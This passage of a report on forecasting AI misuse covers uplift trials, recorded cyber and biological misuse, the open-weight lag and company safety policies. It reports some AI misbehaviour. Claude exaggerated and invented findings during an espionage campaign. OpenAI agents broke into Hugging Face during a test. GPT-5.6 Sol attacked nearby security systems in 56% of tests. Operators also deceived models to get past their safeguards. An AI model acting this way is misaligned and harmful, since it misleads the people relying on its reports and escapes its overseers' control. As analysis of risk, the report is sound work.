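The forecasting error for the internet group could be due to chance. Because so few people succeeded, that group's true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 15%, which includes the overall median forecast of 12%. For the AI group, the range is about 1% to 13%, which excludes even the superforecasters' forecast of 16%.

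The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate for both groups, but the ratio between their two median forecasts was the closest to the actual ratio. They mainly overestimated how many beginners could do the work at all, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was when they were beginners themselves. The superforecasters judged the difficulty better but still expected AI to double the success rate.

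The differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. A ranking of respondents on 12 questions gives somewhat better evidence that the superforecasters did best. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. None of the 17 virologists made the top 15, which would happen only about one time in 65 if virologists were as good as everyone else. But this is one trial, and Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from it.

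#### What forecasters changed afterwards

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the respondents answered again after seeing the trial results and each other's forecasts. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty people kept their estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

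The small revision was reasonable because the trial tested only beginners, while the outbreak question also covered skilled attackers and laboratory accidents. Forecasters also disagreed with one another by much more than they revised their estimates. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed in the second survey, but respondents had seen one another's answers, so they had not necessarily become more accurate.

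Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to forecast the risk of an outbreak given different results from a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026. If 5% of the AI group succeeded, the median forecast was 0.3%. At 25% it was 0.7%, and at 50% it was 1.3%. A tenfold rise in beginners' success went with roughly a fourfold rise in forecast risk. These conditional forecasts are more useful than those based on a test score, because beginners' success in the trial is closer to the harm.

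For an actual repeat of the trial, the median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Respondents had first expected 27% from mid-2025 models, but now expected only about a quarter of that from models a year newer. They also agreed closely, with the middle half of the 2026 forecasts between 6% and 7.5%. In a trial of the same size, the only result in that range would be five successes out of 77. Even if the true success rate were 7%, chance would produce a different result more than 80% of the time.

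The 2026 forecast is still untested. It may be too low, since newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the DNA task. Forecasters who had overestimated AI's help may have overcorrected by treating the trial as a guide to future models.

### Too slow on tests, too fast in the laboratory

Both errors could come from mistakenly assuming that a model able to match virologists at troubleshooting could also guide a beginner through the work. Forecasters who assumed this would consider such a model very advanced and expect it to take years. When it arrived early, they would expect beginners to start succeeding. However, two surveys with different respondents cannot establish that this assumption caused the errors.

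The second error was specific to laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues found that models of the same generation gave novices large gains on computer-based biology tasks. Cyber forecasts also mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, and in cyber work the model can act without a person. The surveys therefore do not support a general rule that people overestimate uplift. They suggest that forecasters should make separate predictions for test scores, help with computer-based tasks and help with laboratory work, and expect more delay where a person has to do physical work.

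An alarm based on a conditional forecast would have gone off in April 2025 if it had been tied to the virology test, but the Active Site result suggests that models at that time gave beginners little help with the full laboratory task. An alarm tied to a laboratory trial would be more accurate, but the models tested would already be many months old.

### A forecast with dates

In the second half of 2025, one forecaster published median dates for when AI models would reach four levels of biological ability. The dates are specific enough to compare with what companies have decided since.

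| Ability | Forecast | Determinations by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping experts with known weapons | Already reached | OpenAI said in 2025 that o3 could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat |
| Helping novices with known weapons | Late 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic had applied the matching safeguards as a precaution by July 2025; in September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities |
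| Helping experts develop novel weapons | Late 2026 | Anthropic decided in September and November 2026 that its newest models had not reached CB-2 |
| Helping novices develop novel weapons | Early 2028 | Not yet due |

The predicted date for novice help is about right if a company's statement is enough to show that a threshold has been crossed, but this depends on which kind of statement counts. Companies made precautionary decisions before late 2025, while Anthropic made its plainer judgement that a model "has CB-1 capabilities" well after that.

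The predicted date for the novel weapons threshold has almost arrived, and no company has declared the threshold crossed. The forecaster based the date on METR's time horizons for software tasks. GPT-5 could complete tasks that take people about two hours and 17 minutes with a 50% success rate, and this horizon had been doubling roughly every four months. On that trend, models would complete eight-hour tasks 50% of the time by April 2026 and 80% of the time by about December. The forecaster assumed that a model this reliable could help experts with advanced research, but warned that results from other fields were very weak evidence about biology.

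Events have supported the warning. AISI estimates that the best models of April 2026 already had an 80% time horizon of more than eight hours on hacking tasks when given a large token budget. Horizons therefore grew as fast as the forecast required, or faster, in at least one neighbouring field. The biological determination did not follow, because the models lacked judgement and original ideas rather than the ability to work for a long time.

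Anthropic also changed its threshold in 2026. The 2025 version concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes that already had expert teams, including help that greatly sped up their existing work. The new version concerns replacing scarce experts. The time savings that Mowshowitz quotes for Mythos 5.2 would count for more under the old wording.

Even with a fixed threshold, scoring a median date reveals little about a forecaster's accuracy, because a 50% chance by that date earns a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. A forecaster who also gave 10% and 90% dates would risk a worse score. For CB-2, forecasters also have few measurements on which to base those dates. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the Mythos 5.1 decision, knew of no automated test for this threshold newer than one from May 2026.

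### Predicting uplift from test scores

Surveys rely on judgement about how test scores relate to practical help. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose estimating that relationship from data. They express uplift as a ratio rather than a difference, and suggest a regression of the form:

uplift = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × (score on test 1) + *β*₂ × (score on test 2) + …

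Researchers would estimate the *β* values from models that have both test scores and uplift trial results. They could then predict a new model's uplift from its test scores, which take days to collect, and run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction exceeded a set level. Vaccaro and colleagues would use different tests for biology and cyber.

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers had four trials and one test.

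| Imaginary model | Test score | Uplift in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1.1 |
| B | 30% | 1.3 |
| C | 40% | 1.8 |
| D | 50% | 2.0 |

The best-fitting line is uplift = 0.43 + 0.032 × score, with the score in percentage points. It predicts an uplift of about 2.7 for a new model that scores 70%. The line explains 97% of the variation in the four trials, but the 95% interval for the prediction runs from 1.9 to 3.5, because four points are very few and a score of 70% is well outside the range they cover. Adding more tests to the formula would not solve the problem, because a formula with three tests could usually fit any four trial results exactly, even if the tests had nothing to do with uplift.

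Data from real trials are much less tidy. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much AI models help people with harmful tasks. Four entries include no sample size, and four include no effect size. Claude Sonnet 3.7 has uplifts of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.3, and Claude Opus 4 has uplifts of 2.5 and 1.8. A regression on test scores couldn't explain these differences between results for the same model, because each model has only one score on a given test. The differences come from the tasks, the participants and chance.

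The ratio also depends on how often people succeed without AI. For growing cells in the Active Site trial, it could not have exceeded 1.8, because more than half of people succeeded without AI. Where nobody succeeds without AI, any success with it makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly treat that case as a warning that the model has given people a new ability, but a regression cannot use an infinite value. Trials with very different baselines therefore should not be fitted with the same regression line.

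The relationship between test scores and uplift may also change as models improve. Beginners might gain almost nothing until a model's advice is reliable at every step, and then gain a great deal from a small further improvement. A straight line fitted to the early trials would then underestimate later uplift. Another problem arises when a test stops distinguishing between models. Anthropic's recent models have almost the same score on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a regression on that test would predict almost the same uplift for each of them, even if their uplift in a laboratory differed widely.

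Researchers could reduce some of these problems by repeating one trial design and including an older model each time. If beginners using the older model did better than in the previous trial, the difference would come from the participants or the procedure, and researchers could adjust for it when judging the new model. Researchers would still need several such trials before the regression's predictions were narrow enough to use.

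## Recorded misuse and open-weight models

Records of real misuse offer another way to date when AI models became useful to attackers. By September 2025, a state-backed group was using a model to do most of its hacking, and by 2026 individuals were using models to break into dozens of organisations. In biology, scientists have asked models for help with risky research, but no company has reported an attempted attack. These cases give only the latest possible dates, since each kind of misuse may have been feasible long before anyone caught it.

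### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to the Chinese state and confirms a handful of break-ins.

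The operators chose the targets, built software to coordinate several copies of Claude, and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence officers. The operators approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes on a stage that took Claude 1 to 4 hours.

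A state could have run this campaign without AI by using more hackers. The tools were mostly open source, and Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that independent analysts thought the coordination and volume were what was new. If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff can attack five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller because the operators had to check Claude's claims. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work.

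Anthropic caught the group about two weeks before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI later found could reliably complete only 16-minute hacking tasks. OpenAI did not deploy a model that it rated High in cybersecurity until five months later. Skilled people who could divide up the work and correct mistakes therefore got substantial help from a model that could not have carried out a long attack alone. A forecaster who waited for a model to complete a whole attack in a test would have predicted this kind of misuse too late.

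### Later cyber cases

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, found that attackers in late 2025 were mainly using AI to work faster. Later cases involve more independent models and smaller teams. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Swedish news report from October, *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026), describes a lone hacker whom the security company NorForge had tracked. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), published in November, reports a break-in in which no human was involved at any stage.

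The last column of the table is an inference, since nobody can rerun an attack without the model.

| Attacker | What the model did | What people did | Possible without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Ran phishing, organised stolen data, and rebuilt malware when security software detected it | Chose targets and refined the automated workflows | Yes, but more slowly |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Did nearly all the work of stealing login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours | Set goals and extorted victims | Yes, with more people or time |
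| French-speaking activist | Scouted targets, helped to write an exploit, and built a search service for the stolen data | Chose 42 political and related targets | Probably not at this scale by one person |
| Chinese-speaking lone hacker | Did almost all the work of breaking into over 100 companies' websites | Set up the campaign | Single break-ins, yes; the whole campaign at this cost, doubtful |
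| Russian-speaking hackers in Google's report | Found flaws, wrote exploits and used them | Built and configured the system | Yes, but more slowly and with people involved |

The activist breached at least 14 of the 42 targets, and Anthropic says that campaigns of this kind would previously have required teams. A good programmer might have managed part of it alone, so the case is better evidence of what AI adds to an individual than of what it adds to a novice. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes someone who seems to have been a novice. The hacker breached 14 companies but left serious flaws in his own work.

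The campaign that NorForge tracked shows how cheap such attacks have become. It began on September 25, and by mid-October the hacker's agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites. They succeeded with about 8% of them, at a cost of around $50 per success, or roughly $4 per website tried. At that price, an attacker can profit from small online shops that were not worth the effort before. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that a researcher watched the break-ins as they happened, so this account does not depend on an AI company describing its own product.

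According to Anthropic, none of the operations in its report needed an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched software. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly concluded in August that AI does not yet let attackers into systems with sound basic security. But there are signs this is changing. The activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, on at least four sites. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to produce more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor) in one month. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI.

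Otto also reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is probably too large to be chance, but the count includes zero-days exploited without AI, and defenders may have become better at detecting attacks. Many AI-written exploits fail. After the vendor patched two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work.

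The well-known incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test does not belong in this record, because no person was trying to harm the company. Woodward and Rogoyski treat it as a failure of containment. The incident is evidence of what the models could do, but not of whether criminals could get the same help.

### Anthropic's biological cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes five cases of research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but its classifiers fully stopped the original requests in only one case. Some news coverage nevertheless said the company had "blocked" this work.

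| Research | Claude's help | Effect of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more harmful | None with the original grant application; later, editing of research documents | Blocked the original requests |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Mostly clerical help with planning, analysis and writing | Confined the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | A complete grant application, written by Opus 5 in about an hour | None, as the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
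| A catalogue of venom toxins and software to optimise them | Development of both | Little, by design |
| Redesign of several toxins | Computational work and progress reports | Little, by design |

These users got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and some hid what they were working on. The software platform behind the chikungunya requests served dozens of researchers. After Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, its operator returned within days and began sending biology questions to more permissive models.

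It is much less clear that Claude gave anyone a dangerous ability they lacked. The users were working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, so we can learn almost nothing about novices from these cases. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic judged the uplift limited. Opus 5's grant application shows that a newer model can do more of a scientist's desk work, but not that the proposed experiments would succeed or that the scientist could not have written the application alone.

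Intent is the hardest part to establish. All five projects could have served medicine or defence, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld names partly because it was unsure of their aims. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* concludes from Anthropic's report that there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. The hacking cases support that conclusion, but the biological cases are not clear evidence of attempted misuse.

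In a contrasting case involving conventional weapons, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired one, which left little doubt about their intent. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

Anthropic says its biological cases are not evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The useful finding for forecasters is that trained people with laboratories want these models enough to evade controls.

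### What incident records miss

A company can only see misuse of its own service, and it misses some of that. The French-speaking activist ran the campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the traffic blended in with theirs. The chikungunya platform used a service that kept no record of its users' conversations. When people run an open-weight model on their own hardware, no AI company has a record of it. If attackers move to models that nobody monitors, the number of known cases could fall while misuse rises.

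The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical ones, so nobody can use them to estimate how common misuse is or how often it succeeds. The company also has a commercial interest in appearing to have both powerful models and effective safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some developers are spreading "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt" when they warn about dangerous models. Outside confirmation makes such reports more credible, as when Microsoft published its own account of one method the Russian-speaking spies used.

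Anthropic found no hacking or biological misuse of its Fable and Mythos models. Its safeguards may have worked, attackers may have found older models good enough, or the company may have missed something. The record doesn't show which explanation is right, and they have very different implications for when the newest models could cause harm.

Capable attackers are so rare that a record without catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. If ten groups a year attempted a biological attack and AI raised each group's chance of success from 1% to 5%, a year without a successful attack would still be 60% likely.

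Researchers can learn more from rare events by deciding in advance what they expect. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. They finish with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. Publishing these predictions beforehand makes it harder for anyone to claim after an attack that it fits whatever they already believed.

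But predictions about how an attack will happen can't serve as a warning, because nobody can score them until it has happened. Forecasters could apply the same method to earlier signs, such as when the cost of a successful break-in will fall below $10, or when a court will first convict someone without scientific training of using AI to make a toxin. If these signs appeared sooner than forecast, the forecaster would have reason to bring forward the dates for worse events.

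### When open-weight models catch up

A closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, usually crosses a capability threshold first. An open-weight model crosses it later, and that date also matters because the model has no lasting safeguards. Anterola and colleagues assumed that an open-weight model would do twice the harm of a public service.

In July 2026, the British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks, and with the best American closed models.

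| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress in The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Exploits that could run any code on the target, out of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 software | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had to switch off the safeguards on the closed models to measure what those models could do, so an ordinary criminal would have found them less useful than the table suggests.

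Whether Kimi K3 has "caught up" depends on the measure. It met Anterola and colleagues' minimum cyber threshold by completing The Last Ones once in ten attempts, 100 days after Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview. But with so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and it was far behind at writing exploits. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody first gave it access to them.

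The agencies called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and because of how the company hosted the model, the testers ran only a few of their tests. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights under a licence that lets other companies host the model. Users can now train it further for hacking, so the July scores may understate what it can do. But few people will be able to run it at home, because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each. Most attackers would have to rent hardware or use a hosting company, which could monitor them.

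### Using the lag to make a forecast

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, written shortly before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, measures the delay between closed and open-weight models. For each open-weight model, AISI finds the closed model with similar scores and compares release dates:

lag = open-weight release date − release date of the closed model it matches

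The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on separate hacking tasks, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones it matched only Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The true lag may be slightly shorter, because AISI made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance. Open-weight models were also cheaper, with a full attempt at The Last Ones costing about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model.

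Adding the lag to the date when a closed model crossed a threshold gives a forecast for open-weight models.

| Closed model | Available from | Open-weight match with a lag of 4–7 months | With a lag of 6–10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones | April 7, 2026 | August to November 2026 | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical | September 3, 2026 | January to April 2027 | March to July 2027 |

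If one completion counts as a match, Kimi K3 matched Mythos Preview about three weeks earlier than the range in the first row, but it did not succeed as often as Mythos Preview. A forecaster has to decide before the results come in whether one completion is enough or a match requires the same success rate.

This method is more useful than extrapolating a trend, because it starts from something that has already happened. Predicting when an open-weight model will match Astra does not require knowing which time horizon corresponds to OpenAI's Critical threshold. The method gives defenders a date to prepare for, though whether such a short lag defeats safety requirements is a separate question. Its weakness is that it assumes future lags will resemble past ones. AISI warns that its estimate does not show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

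The lag between open-weight and frontier models can shorten without the gap in ability narrowing. In 2025, when AISI estimated that hacking time horizons doubled every eight months, a typical lag of eight months meant a twofold difference in horizon. With the later doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of five and a half months means a difference of about 2.3 times. Faster progress alone could therefore explain the shorter lag. If frontier progress slowed, the lag might lengthen again even if the gap in ability did not grow.

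The lag may also depend on who can use the best closed models. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says it disrupted covert distillation of Claude by seven Chinese labs after February 2026, and counted over 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July. Its research found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities even when the answers contain little about biology or hacking, but does not pass on the safeguards. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has an interest in emphasising the problem. If Anthropic is right, restricting a model to vetted customers would limit direct misuse and also delay when open-weight models cross the threshold. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were not open to the public.

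None of these estimates applies to biology. AISI measured only cyber ability and cautions against drawing conclusions about other kinds. The starting date for a biology estimate would also be uncertain. In 2025, companies began treating models as possibly able to help novices make known weapons, but Anthropic did not state that a model could do this until more than a year later. Open-weight models would reach this ability in 2027 if the count starts from Anthropic's statement, but may already have reached it if the count starts from 2025.

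## What crossing a threshold triggers today

The date a company says a model has crossed a threshold matters mainly because of the duties that follow. As of December 2026, most of these duties come from companies' own policies. Laws in the European Union and California require the largest developers to have such policies but let each developer choose its own thresholds. Governments can also act without any threshold, as the United States did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to suspend two models.

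### The companies' own rules

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 but applied the existing thresholds to Astra in September.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
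|---|---|---|---|
| What the company assesses | Help with known and novel chemical and biological weapons; the risk of sabotage by models; automation of AI research | Ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Uplift in weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation; automation of AI research; misalignment |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
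| Before development continues | No automatic halt | At Critical, safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk | Tighter security for the model's weights as thresholds are reached |
| Before release | For chemical and biological thresholds, at least the safeguards already in place | At High, safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk | Approval of a written case that the risk is acceptable |
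| Exceptions | Stronger measures depend on what competitors do | Requirements may change if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards | Security levels are recommendations for the whole industry |

Google DeepMind also sets warning levels. Its tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a threshold, so the company has time to prepare a response.

OpenAI's framework most clearly ties reaching a threshold to a required action. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the model's risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. But OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient. The Decoder reported when the framework came out that the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, makes recommendations and management makes the final decision.

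Under the framework, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder reports that overall risk must not increase as a result. How much this restricts OpenAI depends on whether the baseline includes the risk from the other developer's model. If it does, and that model already gives attackers the same help, OpenAI could argue that weakening its own safeguards would add almost no risk.

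#### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic used to have the strictest written rule. From 2023 it described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it could not build those safeguards in time. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if it paused while less careful developers carried on.

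*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that the old commitment was always conditional. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the 2024 version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong measures that it could weaken because of competitors, whereas it now starts from weaker measures and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

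The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the difference is large for novel weapons. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic promises to extend its existing level of protection to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, and advise policymakers on how to detect them. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get past the safeguards or steal the model. This would probably require security at about the fourth level of RAND's scale, which is meant to stop theft by states, and Anthropic does not promise to reach that level alone.

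Two of Anthropic's commitments involve delay. If it has a clear lead, it will hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. But both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated AI research. A model that crossed the CB-2 threshold but not the research threshold would trigger neither, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

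If Anthropic proceeds largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the risk report.

#### The missing cyber category

The February rewrite also removed an unfinished category, "Cyber Operations". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had listed it among abilities that needed further study. The category covered models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of unknown security flaws. Anthropic had not decided what level of ability should count as a threshold or which safeguards should follow. It had promised to consult experts, test its models and consider restricting access to any that had advanced cyber skills.

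Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer includes the category for cyberattacks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for its removal. They suggest Anthropic may have come to think that cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy addresses.

Six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, although no cyber threshold in its policy required the restriction. A forecaster who relied on that policy would have underestimated how much the company would restrict a powerful hacking model.

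### Claude Opus 4: safeguards before certainty

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, although it had not established that the model needed them. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold or "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It also had to check that the model did not need the next level of protection.

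Anthropic called the required protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). They had to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model (the deployment standard) and protect its weights from theft by non-state actors (the security standard).

These safeguards were available in May because Anthropic had started work on them well before. In October 2024, Anthropic had published a non-binding plan with four layers:

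1. Access controls, with adjusted safeguards for vetted users who have a beneficial purpose.
2. Classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and can interrupt an answer.
3. Slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model.
4. A rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

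The plan came seven months before Opus 4. If Anthropic had started only after testing the model, the precaution would have required a long delay.

Anthropic also narrowed the security standard eight days before the release. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated employees working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few capable employees. This is a reasonable argument for a threshold about novices, but the company still relaxed part of a requirement just before it had to meet it.

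Version 3.4 has no equivalent rule for uncertain cases. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it discusses whether it believes it has crossed each threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. It has continued to treat models as CB-1 when unsure, but that decision now depends more on its judgement than on a written presumption.

### Astra: safeguards after a finding

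OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards after tests had already shown that Astra had the ability. Its Preparedness Framework required protections during development at the Critical level, but in 2025 the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the company for not yet working out how it would respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI had to settle many of the details when it already had such a model.

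The formal designation came 26 days after OpenAI first could not rule out Critical and two days before the release. During those weeks, OpenAI delayed parts of development and release while it worked on two problems: people using Astra for attacks, and the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised, which could happen inside the company as well as after release.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. On a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers provided another layer of protection, and OpenAI placed stricter limits on accounts it considered higher risk.

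OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions by giving the models very hard hacking tasks and leaving surrounding security systems as tempting targets. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its work. It expected these checks to interrupt some legitimate tasks, including defensive ones.

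OpenAI concluded that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It published test results, but did not quantify the remaining risk or the most it would accept. So outsiders could not calculate whether the safeguards met the standard, though they could see that crossing the threshold had led to real work and delay.

### AI research: a threshold met by forecast

In November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met a threshold for automated AI research, largely because of models it had not yet built. The threshold doesn't measure misuse, but it affects every forecast of misuse. Anthropic warns that if AI speeds up AI development, all the other threats in its policy could develop very quickly.

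A company can meet the threshold in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Alternatively, AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
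- It must be plausible that automation of research accounts for much of the increase, in a way that makes further acceleration likely.

In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the rate, because progress also depends on other inputs.

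Anthropic revised this definition repeatedly. In February 2026, the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

The word "expect" means that a forecast is enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended S-1 on November 10 that it had met the threshold. An S-1 is the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic based its statement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Such a trigger can give a company more time to prepare, but outsiders can't check an expectation the way they could check a test result.

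Meeting the threshold does not stop development. Anthropic's policy instead lists work that the company will do:

- Pursue ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers.
- Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including misconduct by staff or models.
- Test its models systematically for undesirable behaviour.
- Become better at finding jailbreaks than the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn money for reporting them.
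- Publish its findings in risk reports, with review by at least one independent expert body.

A forecast's effect on the commitments to delay is less clear. These apply when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and concludes that the model itself crosses the research threshold. But the acceleration test concerns the pace of progress, which is not a property of any single model. If Anthropic expects only future models to cross the threshold, it still has to decide whether "imminently" applies.

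### What the law requires

The three main laws and codes impose duties on developers based on the amount of computing power and, in the American laws, also revenue. They require those developers to define their own capability thresholds rather than setting any themselves.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Voluntary way to comply with duties already in force | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
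| Main developers covered | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training calculations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar to California |
| Capability thresholds | Developer defines measurable tiers of risk | Developer describes its own | Developer describes its own |
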